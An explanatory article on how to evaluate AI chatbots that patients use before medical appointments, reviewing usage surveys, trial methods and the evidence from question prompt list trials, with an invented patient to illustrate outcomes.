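# How to evaluate patient-facing AI tools used before clinical appointments

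## What are pre-visit AI tools, and how could they change a consultation?

Pre-visit AI tools are programs that patients use before a medical appointment to get more from it. Most of the recent ones run on large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, which generates fluent text in reply to what the user types or dictates. Some help the patient work out what to ask, while others collect the patient's history and send the clinician a summary before the appointment.

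Much of the appeal of pre-visit AI tools comes from how short consultations are. A routine primary care visit lasts 15 to 20 minutes in the United States and often ten or less in Britain and Japan, according to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Patients also don't always get to their main worry. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a review of AI history-taking, cites a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patient and doctor described the main complaint differently in about a third of cases. It also cites an experiment with 20 family doctors in which asking patients whether there was "something else" to discuss left fewer concerns unaddressed without lengthening visits. If one short question can do that, a ten-minute AI chat the night before might change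 a visit a good deal, for better or worse.

### How many people already do this

About a third of American adults ask chatbots health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports 34% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, and KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (March 2026) reports 32% over the past year. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, so the people with the most appointments use chatbots least.

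None of those numbers measures how many people use AI to prepare for a visit, but a Gallup survey comes closer. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on more than 5,500 adults surveyed between October and December 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information. Of those who had done so in the previous 30 days, 59% used it for their own research before seeing a doctor. Tan and colleagues apply that figure, as "6 in 10", to the whole quarter, which is a little generous because Gallup put the question only to recent users. Recent users who research before a visit therefore make up less than 15% of adults.

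An Ohio State University poll of 1,007 adults included the most direct question about using AI to prepare for appointments. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that 20% used it this way. The same poll found that 62% used AI to understand symptoms, far above Pew's 25%, so the Ohio State figures are probably percentages of AI users, not of all adults. A guess that one adult in ten uses AI to prepare for appointments would fit both polls, though neither pollster set out to measure that share.

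In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past month. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that about 66 million people have ever used AI for health advice, and 14% of that is roughly 9 million. A study that enrols people when they arrive at the clinic will miss those who skip the visit.

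### Three kinds of tool, one breathless patient

Take an invented patient, Joan, who is 58 and sees her doctor on Thursday. For two months she has run out of breath on the stairs, and lately her ankles swell by evening. She takes a tablet for blood pressure. She also buys ibuprofen for a sore knee, a drug that can make the body retain fluid. Work has gone badly this year and she half suspects nerves. (Had the breathlessness been severe, she would have had no business typing about it: Cedars-Sinai's *How to Use AI Before Your Doctor Visit*, a hospital's guide for patients, lists severe shortness of breath among the symptoms that need urgent medical attention.)

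Suppose Joan opens a general chatbot without anyone suggesting it. This is the most common case; 61% of Gallup's recent users had used a general conversational system. She types that she gets breathless on stairs and has been under stress. The chatbot returns a readable page of possible causes, with anxiety near the top. It doesn't take her ibuprofen into account because she didn't think to mention it. On Thursday, her doctor will hear only whatever she chooses to repeat, if anything. EMARKETER's *Gen Z is most likely to hide AI health use from doctors* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,186 American adults in which about one in five had hidden their use of AI for health from their physician.

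Jordan Dale, a hospital doctor in Houston, describes patients much like Joan in an interview, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026). They arrive with a different diagnosis from an AI tool and turn out not to have given it their full list of medications. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in 2026, lets users upload their medical records. Joan's records would include her prescription, but probably not a painkiller she buys off the shelf.

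A skilled user can get much more from the same chatbots. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Campos, facing a wait of months for a dermatologist, gave several chatbots his father's clinical notes, blood results and photographs of a severe rash. Their output linked the rash to his father's kidney disease. Campos checked the suggestions online and by email with medical professionals, and the rash had mostly cleared before the appointment. This is Campos's own account of a single case, and the rash might have cleared on its own.

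If Joan uses a preparation tool, the output goes to her. The tool that Tan and colleagues built at Google first gathers context about the type of visit, her symptoms and the relevant history. It then describes what is likely to happen on Thursday, such as the questions the doctor may ask and the tests the doctor may order. It also gives general health information in plain language and drafts a list of the topics most worth raising. A recap, updated after every turn, collects all this. The tool gathers only as much context as the later steps require, and the researchers leave the proper history to the clinician. Joan arrives with a short agenda (her ankles, tests, and what to do if her symptoms get worse), but the tool gives her doctor nothing to read.

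An intake tool reverses that. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one called PreA at two hospitals in western China. Joan would speak or type her way through eight to ten exchanges, which took patients about three and a half minutes on average. PreA would then use her answers to generate a report with her symptoms, medical and family history, suggested tests, preliminary diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The model produces one to three possible diagnoses, each with the evidence for and against it. The specialist would read the report on her phone before they spoke, which took 15 seconds on average. Joan would get less out of it than the doctor, though she would get to rehearse her story.

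Some tools both take a patient's history for the clinician and prepare the patient for the visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took the history and then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and the same list of diagnoses in advance. For evaluation, AMIE counts as an intake tool that also prepares the patient.

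### The patient route and the clinician route

A pre-visit tool can change a consultation by affecting what the patient says, asks and understands, and what the clinician has read before the patient speaks. Intake tools can do both, but general chatbots and preparation tools work almost entirely through the patient.

The patient route could lead to a better conversation. Joan remembers to mention her ankles, asks whether she needs a test, and understands the answer because she has already come across the terms. In Gallup's survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident in talking with a provider or asking questions. These people chose to use AI and were reporting on themselves, so the figure shows only that such a benefit is plausible. Sorin and Klang report that clinicians interviewed by the AMIE researchers also described patients arriving with better-organised thoughts and questions.

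This route could do harm if the patient arrives with a wrong explanation and tells the story to fit. Healthcasts' *Navigating clinical care when patients consult ChatGPT first*, a post on a physicians' network, gives a second-hand example. An ophthalmologist saw a patient who complained of "a curtain cutting across their visual field", the textbook sign of a detached retina. The examination was normal. The patient then admitted to having exaggerated milder, passing disturbances for fear that the doctor would miss the detachment ChatGPT had suggested. An eye examination could settle the matter quickly, but Joan's doctor will depend more on her account, and if she has convinced herself that the problem is anxiety, she may not mention her ankles.

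The benefit on the clinician route is that the doctor already has a history when the consultation starts. If the intake questions cover medicines bought without a prescription, the history includes the ibuprofen, and the doctor can use the visit to examine Joan and explain things to her. The harm is a wrong summary that looks finished. Sorin and Klang give an example that could be Joan's, in which a patient's "I think this is anxiety" becomes "Symptoms caused by anxiety" in the summary, turning her guess into a finding. A doctor who reads the summary first may anchor on it, which means giving too much weight to the first explanation and adjusting too little to later evidence.

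A tool that informs both the patient and the doctor can also make one source look like two that agree. If the chat has told Joan that anxiety is likely, the doctor may read this in the summary and then hear it from her, though both reports came from the tool.

### How a trial tells help from harm

Asking Joan on Friday whether the tool helped won't tell us much, since she can't know how Thursday would have gone without it. The AMIE study has the same limit. Its patients were satisfied and its clinicians found the output useful, but every patient used AMIE, so there is no one to compare them with. The researchers present it as a feasibility study, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. To measure an effect, researchers need a control group of people who go without the tool, and they have to decide what that group gets instead, which is called the comparator. In the Chinese trial of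 PreA, Tao and colleagues gave control patients no chatbot, and the specialists saw a report with only the patient's age and sex. In Google's trial, Tan and colleagues gave control patients a chatbot on the same underlying model with minimal instructions, so the trial tests whether a structured conversation works better than a plain one.

Randomisation means assigning people to groups by chance. Without it, the study would compare people who like these tools with people who don't, and polls show these groups already differ in age, education and income. With enough people, randomisation evens out such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure. Tao and colleagues randomised 2,138 people into three equal groups: PreA alone, PreA with staff support, and no PreA.

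Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which intervention, so that their hopes and loyalties don't bias the results. Patients are hard to blind here because they know whether they have just used a chatbot. The PreA patients knew, and this may have influenced some of their more favourable ratings. Raters are easier to blind. The three clinicians who rated conversations for Tan and colleagues didn't know the study design or which model had produced the text.

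A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because of chance in who took part. Pew Research Center (2026) gives its June survey a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way at the 95% level, so the range around its 34% result is roughly 32% to 36%. If Pew repeated the survey many times and calculated a range each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true share. Smaller groups give wider ranges. Two weeks after using Google's control chatbot, 13 people had seen a clinician and answered the follow-up survey, and nine of them said the visit had matched the expectations set in the chat. That is 69%, with an interval from about 42% to 87%. Researchers call a difference between two groups statistically significant when the interval around it excludes zero.

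The standardised mean difference, or SMD, makes it possible to compare results on different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual falls from the average. In the PreA trial, consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without the tool and 3.14 minutes with it, a difference of 1.27 minutes. The standard deviations were 2.77 and 2.25. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the root gives a combined figure of 2.52, so:

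SMD = (4.41 − 3.14) / 2.52 ≈ 0.50

Patients also rated ease of communication on a five-point scale, averaging 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without. The same calculation gives an effect size of about 0.68. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Minutes and rating points can't be compared directly, but measured by effect size, the 0.55-point difference in ratings was larger than the 1.27-minute difference.

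One weakness of the SMD is that it depends on how much patients vary, as well as on the tool's effect. If consultation lengths had varied half as much, the same 76-second difference would have given an SMD of about 1. The SMD also doesn't measure whether shorter consultations were better.

### The question prompt list, and where the likeness ends

Long before chatbots, researchers were trying to improve consultations by helping patients prepare. A question prompt list (QPL) is a prepared list of questions that patients receive before a consultation and choose from. Joan's might be a printed sheet with "What could be causing this?", "Do I need any tests?" and "Could any of my medicines be involved?" She ticks two and takes the sheet in with her. If she ticks the question about medicines, the ibuprofen comes up, even though the sheet wasn't written specifically for her.

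This kind of list is the closest older equivalent of a pre-visit tool. Patients also receive it before the visit, and it is meant to change the conversation that follows. Trials have found that such lists get patients to ask more questions. Tan and colleagues call their agent a modernised, interactive extension of the tradition. They note that clinicians must spend time writing paper lists, that each list is tied to a condition, and that many presuppose a diagnosis and a fair level of health literacy. Joan has no diagnosis yet, so a list written for heart failure or asthma would be of little use to her.

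AI tools prompt patients as printed lists do, but they also do more. Unlike a list, a chatbot's output includes claims about Joan, for instance that her symptoms fit anxiety, which can be wrong and depend on what she happened to type. The printed sheet is the same for every patient, whereas two people with the same illness can get different advice from a chatbot. An intake tool also passes its interpretation on to the doctor. Trials of prompt lists can therefore give a fair idea of how far prompting alone changes a conversation. They provide much less evidence about wrong answers, and almost none about the effects of giving the doctor information beforehand, since the patient keeps the sheet.

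## What did trials of question prompt lists find?

On average, a question prompt list gets patients to ask slightly more questions, and trials have found little reliable effect on anything else. The broadest summary is a Cochrane systematic review by Kinnersley, Edwards and colleagues (2009). *Interventions before consultations for helping patients address their information needs* covers 33 randomised trials with 8,244 patients. Fifteen trials used only written materials, from ready-made questions to forms on which patients wrote their own. Others used coaching, in which a person helped the patient work out what to ask, or combined the two. In 26 trials, patients got this help in the waiting room. Twenty trials gave the control group a dummy intervention of about the same length, such as a booklet on the clinic's opening hours.

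The reviewers pooled five outcomes, averaging the trials' results and giving larger trials more weight. Anxiety has two rows below because some trials measured it when the patient arrived and others after the consultation.

| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 14 | 2,020 | SMD 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| Satisfaction | 17 | 3,316 | SMD 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
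| Anxiety on arrival | 3 | 372 | −1.56 points | −7.10 to 3.97 |
| Anxiety after the consultation | 6 | 809 | SMD −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.06 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 378 | SMD −0.34 | −0.94 to 0.25 |
| Consultation length | 13 | 3,406 | SMD 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

A positive figure means more of the outcome among patients who had the intervention. Only the intervals for questions and satisfaction exclude zero.

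To turn 0.27 into questions, multiply it by the standard deviation from a particular trial. McCann and Weinman (1996) gave patients in British general practice a leaflet that encouraged them to ask questions. Those with the leaflet asked 3.26 questions on average and those without it 2.37. The standard deviations were 3.02 and 2.54, which combine to about 2.79, so:

0.27 × 2.79 ≈ 0.75 questions

If that held for patients like Joan, three in four might ask one extra question, or one in four might ask three extra. The same SMD corresponds to more questions in a cancer clinic, where patients ask more and vary more in how many they ask. Butow and colleagues (2004) recorded a standard deviation of 9.85 among cancer patients, so an SMD of 0.27 corresponds to about 2.7 questions there.

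The results of the 14 trials behind this estimate vary about as much as chance alone would produce, but the true average is probably a little lower. The estimate leaves out four trials that counted questions, apparently because the reviewers could not get usable figures, and three of them had found no increase in the total. One trial of coaching in Indonesian family planning clinics, by Kim and colleagues (2003), also supplies 39% of the weight. The trials' methods were often poor or poorly described, and only four of the 33 trials gave good evidence that staff could not foresee which group the next patient would join.

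Of the 17 trials that counted questions, 11 found no significant increase, but most of the trials were too small to detect a modest increase reliably. A trial needs about 215 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.27, and among the 14 pooled trials only the Indonesian one was that large.

### The weaker results in the Cochrane review

The gain in satisfaction is tiny. In a British trial by Little and colleagues (2004), control patients averaged 5.25 on the satisfaction scale, with a standard deviation of 0.87. On that scale, a standardized mean difference of 0.09 would be a gain of less than a tenth of a point.

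Kinnersley and colleagues call the drop in anxiety on arrival large, but 1.56 points is only about 0.15 of a standard deviation on the questionnaire those trials used. The average also combines conflicting results. In two trials, heart patients who had received a checklist arrived about four and five points less anxious than controls. In Butow's 2004 trial, cancer patients who had received a preparation package arrived four points more anxious than controls.

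The apparent loss of knowledge is partly an artefact, because two of the five trials gave control patients information about their condition. Without those two, the SMD is −0.26, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.01, and nearly all of that difference comes from one trial with heart patients. This evidence is too weak to conclude that lists reduce patients' knowledge, but the pooled trials also show no sign that patients who ask more questions learn more.

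Consultation length needs more care because clinicians worry about it most. Middleton and colleagues (2006) studied British general practice consultations that lasted about eight minutes, with a standard deviation of roughly four. With that standard deviation, an SMD of 0.10 would add about 25 seconds. That estimate may be slightly low, because the review contains two conflicting sets of times for an American trial by Maly and colleagues (1999). Visits were ten minutes shorter with the intervention in the main analysis but four minutes longer in a separate analysis of timing. The main analysis gives the control visits a standard deviation of 92.7 minutes, which looks like an error, and using the other set of times would raise the pooled SMD to roughly 0.13. The reviewers also found that help given immediately before the consultation did lengthen it significantly (SMD 0.16, 0.03 to 0.29).

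A chatbot that asks follow-up questions resembles a coach more than a sheet of paper. Kinnersley and colleagues found similar effects on question asking for written materials alone, at 0.42 (0.26 to 0.59), and coaching alone, at 0.36 (0.16 to 0.56). Both exceed the overall 0.27 because these subgroups leave out several trials, including the large Indonesian one, which combined coaching with written materials. Coaching raised satisfaction by 0.23 (0.08 to 0.38), compared with 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) for written materials. The reviewers suspect that some patients were partly rating the pleasant session with the coach. A friendly chatbot could inflate satisfaction in the same way.

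### Two trials in Sydney cancer clinics

Most of the Cochrane trials changed only what the patient received. Two trials in Sydney also asked doctors to endorse the list by telling patients that their questions were welcome and then working through the list with them.

Brown, Butow and colleagues randomised 60 people who were seeing one of two oncologists for the first time (*Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, 1999). Twenty had an ordinary consultation. Twenty received a sheet of 17 common questions, such as "Will I need any more tests?" and "Will I get better?", and ticked the ones they wanted to ask. The remaining 20 received the same sheet and a coaching session with a research psychologist, who helped them add questions, discussed what stops people asking, and played the doctor while they rehearsed. In both groups with the sheet, the oncologist endorsed it and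 went through it towards the end of the consultation.

Patients asked a median of 8.5 questions after ordinary preparation, 15 with the sheet, and 13 with the sheet and coaching. The difference among the three groups was not significant. Brown and colleagues then merged the two groups that had the sheet, and their combined median of 14 was significantly higher than the control group's (P = 0.043). This is fairly weak evidence because they merged the groups after seeing that their results were similar. Coaching didn't lead to more questions, perhaps because patients with an endorsed sheet were already asking everything they wanted to. Anxiety, satisfaction and psychological adjustment didn't differ between patients with and without a sheet.

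That trial couldn't separate the effect of the sheet from that of the endorsement, since every patient with a sheet got both. The next trial, reported in *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 2001), tested the sheet with and without endorsement. It randomised 318 patients and nine oncologists. Half the patients received the 17-question sheet 15 to 20 minutes before their first appointment. Some of the oncologists were to endorse the sheet and review every question whenever a patient had one. The others consulted as usual and did not know who had a sheet. There were 158 patients without a sheet, 79 with a sheet and a doctor consulting as usual, and 81 with a sheet and an endorsing doctor.

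Patients asked about the same number of questions in each group. The averages, calculated from group totals, were 11.1 per patient without a sheet, 10.8 with a sheet alone and 11.0 with an endorsed sheet. The sheet did seem to change what patients asked about. Among those who had one, 48% asked at least one question about prognosis (the likely course of their illness), compared with 39% of the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjusting for patients' characteristics (odds ratio 1.60, confidence interval 0.98 to 2.60). The oncologists also gave patients with a sheet slightly more information about prognosis, a median of five items compared with four.

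Endorsement mattered for what happened afterwards:

- **Anxiety.** Immediately after the consultation, the median anxiety score was 37 for patients with a sheet and a passive doctor, 31 for those with an endorsing doctor and 32 for those without a sheet. A week or so later the groups no longer differed.
- **Recall.** In a telephone interview within ten days, patients with an endorsing doctor remembered 52% of what the doctor had told them, compared with 44% for those with a passive doctor. The group without a sheet did not differ significantly from either.
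- **Consultation length.** Consultations averaged 28.5 minutes with an endorsed sheet, 34.4 with a sheet alone and 32.1 without one.

Satisfaction was the same throughout, and so was patients' unmet need for information.

The result for patients given only the question sheet is a concern for pre-visit tools. These patients had the longest consultations and came out more anxious, and their doctors didn't know they had prepared. A preparation tool whose output stays on the patient's phone puts people in much the same position.

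The endorsement result has a weakness, though, because the trial randomly assigned 318 patients to have a sheet or not, but only nine doctors to a style. Consultations averaged 39 minutes with the medical oncologists and 23 with the radiation oncologists, so an uneven split of the two specialties between the endorsing and passive groups could by itself produce a gap of six minutes. Differences in the doctors' manner could affect anxiety and recall in the same way. Brown and colleagues could have dealt with this by comparing each endorsing doctor's patients who had a sheet with the same doctor's patients who did not, but they used a single control group drawn from all nine doctors. They did check for contamination, in which the intervention changes how doctors treat control patients, and found no sign that the endorsing doctors' control patients asked more questions than patients had before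 the trial.

### Later reviews of cancer trials

In *The characteristics and effectiveness of Question Prompt List interventions in oncology*, Brandes, Linn and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 articles and concluded that lists improve communication, psychological and cognitive outcomes for people with cancer. The Italian Medical Oncology Association's guideline, *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, summarises a 16-study review that is almost certainly the same one, and the results it reports are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Patients with a list asked significantly more questions in four of six trials. Two of nine trials found less anxiety some weeks later, and two found more anxiety immediately after the consultation, which subsided within a week. Two of four trials found better recall, and in both the doctor had endorsed the list. The guideline nevertheless recommends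 giving patients a list at their first visits, with the oncologist's encouragement.

The most favourable estimate comes from trials in advanced cancer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Question prompt list intervention for patients with advanced cancer*, found seven trials with 1,059 participants and pooled six of them. The SMD for questions asked was 0.73 (0.28 to 1.18), nearly three times the Cochrane figure. They found no significant improvement in anxiety or quality of life. The trials' results varied widely, with about 83% of the variation beyond what chance would explain, so 0.73 is a poor guide to what the next trial would find. Palliative care may also suit these lists unusually well, since patients have a lot to ask and some of it is hard to raise. Their search ended in August 2021, before an American trial in advanced cancer that found no increase.

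That trial is among the 14 in a wider meta-analysis by Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer*, which covers 2,678 patients with any kind of cancer. Nine of the trials counted questions, and their pooled SMD was 0.24, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.48. This is close to the Cochrane figure but much less robust. Removing any one of six trials changed the conclusion. There was no significant effect on consultation length or satisfaction, but patients found the material helpful (SMD 0.48, 0.16 to 0.81), and two trials showed a gain in shared decision-making (0.33, 0.09 to 0.56).

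Anxiety was slightly higher with question prompt lists (pooled SMD 0.12, 0.02 to 0.22), and the clearest rise came about a week after the consultation. In the larger Sydney trial, however, anxiety rose immediately and the rise had gone by about a week. Han and colleagues also found that dropping either of two trials changed the pooled result. A small, temporary rise in anxiety among cancer patients seems likely, but its timing and cause remain unclear.

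Several individual trials found that question prompt lists did not change the number of questions patients asked. Zetzl and colleagues (2020) gave a list to half of 279 patients in Germany and found no difference in the number of questions the two groups asked. Shirai and colleagues (2012) tested a ten-page sheet of 53 questions in a trial of 63 Japanese patients. Those who received the sheet rated it as useful but asked no more questions than the controls. A Sydney trial by Butow and colleagues (1994) also found no increase in the total, but 35% of patients with the sheet asked about prognosis, compared with 16% of those without it.

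### Does the doctor's endorsement explain who benefits?

*A Systematic Literature Review on Question Prompt Lists in Health Care* (Sansoni, Grootemaat and colleagues, 2014), a report for an Australian government commission, concludes that a suitable list may increase questions if the doctor endorses it and the patient gets it immediately before the consultation, which could explain the mixed results. Among trials that tested a list without coaching, five found that patients asked more questions or raised more concerns, and in four of those the doctor had endorsed the list. Ten others found no difference in the total. The journal version, *Question prompt lists in health consultations* (Sansoni, Grootemaat and Duncan, 2015), covers 42 studies and reaches the same conclusion.

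The best support comes from a trial in Australian palliative care by Clayton and colleagues (2007). The researchers gave patients a long question booklet about 20 minutes before their consultation and asked the doctors to endorse it. These patients asked 2.3 times as many questions as the controls, about four more each, and their consultations covered 23% more issues. Anxiety and satisfaction didn't change. Patients asked more when the doctor endorsed the booklet more fully, and a later analysis found no such link among control patients, who had no booklet. Clayton's group concluded that the booklet and the encouragement work together. But the researchers didn't randomise the degree of encouragement, so doctors may have given more of it to patients who were already keen to ask questions.

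Other evidence counts against endorsement as an explanation of how many questions patients ask. The 2001 Sydney trial randomised endorsement, and patients asked the same number of questions with and without it. In the American trial in advanced cancer, Arthur and colleagues (2023) asked doctors to endorse the sheet for 63 patients and compared them with 67 controls. The groups did not differ in number of questions, consultation length, satisfaction or anxiety.

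Han and colleagues compared lists given alone with lists that came with instructions for the patient or the doctor. They found an SMD for questions of 0.31 (0.10 to 0.52) with instructions and no significant effect without them. But they classed the 2001 Sydney trial, the most direct test of endorsement, as "QPL only", although half the patients who received a sheet saw a doctor who endorsed it and went through it.

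Trials outside cancer care have not shown that endorsement shortens consultations. Middleton and colleagues randomised British general practice patients to fill in an agenda form or not, and their doctors to training in using it or not. Consultations averaged 9.0 minutes with the form and a trained doctor, and 7.1 minutes with neither. The form added 0.2 patient concerns per consultation, the training 0.3 and the two together 0.5. Raising more concerns seems to take more time, and two extra minutes are noticeable in a general practitioner's ten-minute slot. Kinnersley and colleagues pooled the few trials that trained clinicians and found no clear benefit, with a standardised mean difference in satisfaction of −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.12).

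Endorsement is still worth including in a trial of a new tool. The randomised evidence for it covers anxiety, recall and time, and comes from nine oncologists. The evidence that it leads patients to ask more questions comes mostly from comparing trials that also differed in other ways.

### Trials outside cancer clinics

Only three of the 14 trials behind the Cochrane review's pooled estimate of question asking took place in cancer clinics, and they carry about 16% of the weight. The earliest of the 14, by Roter (1977), took place in an American family practice. A health educator spent ten minutes helping each patient write down and practise questions, and these patients asked 2.2 questions on average, compared with 1.2 in the control group. Brown and colleagues note in their 2001 paper that the intervention also increased negative exchanges between doctor and patient. Patients who bring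 a list change the usual order of a consultation, which some doctors may not welcome.

Timing matters for AI tools, which people mostly use at home. An American family medicine trial by Cegala and colleagues (2000) compared a booklet posted to patients a few days ahead with brief advice at the clinic. Patients sent the booklet asked 4.5 questions, those given brief advice asked about 3.4, and controls asked 3.1. This is one of the strongest results in the 2014 review by Sansoni and colleagues. Material sent much earlier has done worse. The review reports that when patients received lists a week or more ahead, many forgot to bring them. In several studies, at most half of the patients offered a list used it. In a trial with heart patients, Bolman and colleagues (2005) found that fewer people used their checklist at each successive appointment. An AI tool that patients have to open themselves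 could lose people in the same way, and trials would then need to count everyone offered the tool.

One older trial comes close to testing an intake tool. Hornberger and colleagues (1997) had American primary care patients mark their concerns on a 25-item checklist and name the three that mattered most. Staff attached the form to the medical record for the physician to address during the visit. These visits covered about 30% more diagnoses and lasted 24 minutes on average, compared with 15 for controls. The increase in length (SMD 0.88) was twice the next largest in the review. However, the trial randomised physicians rather than patients and its analysis ignored this, so part of the increase may come from slower doctors in the checklist group. In the Chinese trial of PreA, by contrast, specialists who read an AI report beforehand had shorter consultations. This may be because a finished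 history saves the doctor from asking questions, while a list of concerns adds topics to discuss.

### What a new tool could reasonably expect

The ranges below are a judgement based on the pooled intervals and the larger trials, so a new tool could fall outside them. They apply only if the tool prompts patients about as well as a good list does, and they exclude any effect of an AI tool suggesting explanations or briefing the clinician.

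| Outcome | Reasonable expectation | How far it rests on cancer care |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | SMD 0.1 to 0.4, or about 0.3 to 1.1 more questions in a short general practice visit | Little: three of 14 pooled Cochrane trials, with a similar average in cancer trials |
| Asking about a hard topic such as prognosis | 9 to 23 percentage points more patients ask at least once | Entirely |
| Satisfaction | SMD 0 to 0.2 | Little: two of 17 pooled trials |
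| Anxiety | SMD −0.2 to 0.2, possibly with a short-lived rise | Heavily for the rise; the falls on arrival come from heart patients |
| Knowledge and recall | No dependable gain; perhaps 8 points more recall if the doctor endorses the list than if not | Recall entirely; knowledge mostly on other conditions |
| Consultation length | No change to about one minute longer in a short visit | Little: two of 13 pooled trials; the shortening with endorsement comes from cancer care |

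These figures are a useful check on unusually large results. Patients who used PreA rated ease of communication higher than controls did, by an SMD of about 0.68, which is several times the effect of question prompt lists on satisfaction. That gap is a reason to look closely at how the trial produced its result, though it doesn't prove a problem, because the two measures differ and PreA also briefed the specialist.

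*Beyond Oncology*, a protocol for a review of lists in other fields, describes the evidence as mainly from cancer care. That is true of the recent reviews and of nearly all the evidence on endorsement. Cancer patients at a first oncology appointment usually know their diagnosis, have half an hour or more, and can use a list written for their disease. Joan has none of these advantages. The Cochrane trials in general practice are closer to her situation, and they suggest that she would ask perhaps one more question in a visit of about the same length or slightly longer. They don't show whether the extra question would get her the right diagnosis. Kinnersley and colleagues also looked for data on harms, but none of the 33 trials reported any.

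## Which outcomes show that a pre-visit tool helped?

What a trial of a pre-visit tool can find depends largely on the outcome it measures. Researchers can measure an immediate effect, such as whether a patient feels prepared before the appointment, or a health outcome, such as whether the patient has the right diagnosis a month later. Immediate effects are cheap to measure and appear quickly. Health outcomes matter more, but many things besides the tool affect them, so a trial needs more patients to detect a difference.

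### Feeling prepared

Tan and colleagues' primary outcome was the patient's own view of the preparation. Right after the chat, patients rated on five-point scales how prepared they felt and how confident they were about what to ask. Researchers outside AI often use the Perceived Efficacy in Patient-Physician Interactions scale, a questionnaire on which patients rate their confidence in getting a doctor to listen and answer.

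These ratings measure confidence, which has some value for a nervous patient. But patients give them before the visit, so the ratings can't reflect what happens during it. If the chat had wrongly convinced Joan that her trouble was stress, she might well give herself a 5.

In the Google trial, 74% of people who used the structured tool felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain chatbot. Two weeks later, 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a clinician. Among them, 72% of the structured tool users and 69% of the chatbot users said they had raised the topics they had prepared. This sample is far too small to show that the structured tool's advantage disappeared during the appointment, but the similar percentages are a reason not to assume that it lasted.

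### Questions asked and concerns addressed

Researchers usually count patients' questions from a recording or transcript of the consultation. In the larger Sydney trial, Brown and colleagues had two coders sort the questions by topic, and the coders agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Bias is a bigger concern than inconsistency. In the Cochrane review, Kinnersley and colleagues found that only seven of the 17 trials that taped consultations reported keeping assessors unaware of which patients had received the intervention.

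The number of questions patients ask can be a poor measure of whether a tool helped, even when the count is reliable. Kinnersley and colleagues accept that asking more questions may itself have little direct benefit for patients. Brown and colleagues planned their 2001 trial around the total number of questions and enrolled enough patients to detect a rise from 5.5 to 7.5. Only questions about prognosis seemed to increase, and the researchers argue that a patient may need to ask only one.

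Counting patients' questions made sense for paper lists because a list contains no answers. If the sheet prompts Joan to wonder whether she needs a test, she has to ask her doctor. A chatbot may tell her before the appointment which tests doctors usually order for breathlessness, and then she has no reason to ask. Fewer questions at the appointment can therefore mean that the tool worked, or that it gave her a wrong answer and she stopped wondering, so the count alone can't show whether the tool helped.

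Suppose Joan has a neighbour, Ruth, with the same symptoms. Before their appointments, both write down the same five concerns: what is causing the breathlessness, whether the swollen ankles are part of it, whether work stress could explain it, whether they need tests, and when they should seek urgent help. Joan, who has not used a tool, asks eight questions. Several are about the first explanation, which she didn't understand, and the appointment ends before they discuss her last two concerns. Ruth has used a preparation tool that explained some of the terms and helped her put her concerns in order. She asks four questions, and the doctor addresses her swollen ankles without being asked.

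| | Joan (no tool) | Ruth (preparation tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8 | 4 |
| Concerns addressed | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Joan asked twice as many questions as the patient who used the tool. The gap of four questions is about 1.4 standard deviations in the British leaflet trial by McCann and Weinman, so the tool would look like a serious failure in a trial that counted questions across many such pairs, even though it clearly succeeded in getting the patient's concerns addressed.

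Researchers can already measure whether a visit addresses patients' concerns. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007) reports an experiment with 20 family doctors in which patients listed their concerns on a survey before the visit, and researchers checked a video of the visit for any that went unaddressed. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, then asked the others either "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "anything" instead of "something". The "something" version eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while the "anything" version had no clear effect. The measure can therefore detect the effect of a very small change with only 224 patients.

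The measure has its own problems when the intervention is a chatbot:

- **Writing the list is a prompt.** Control patients who write down their concerns have done part of what a preparation tool does, which shrinks the measured effect.
- **The tool can lengthen the list.** Researchers need to collect the concerns before anyone opens the tool. Otherwise its users may have more concerns to get through and look worse served.
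- **Some concerns get settled at home.** Ruth might drop one because the chat answered it, and a recording would then show it as unaddressed. A short interview after the visit can find out what answer she now has, and a clinician who doesn't know her group can judge whether it is sound.
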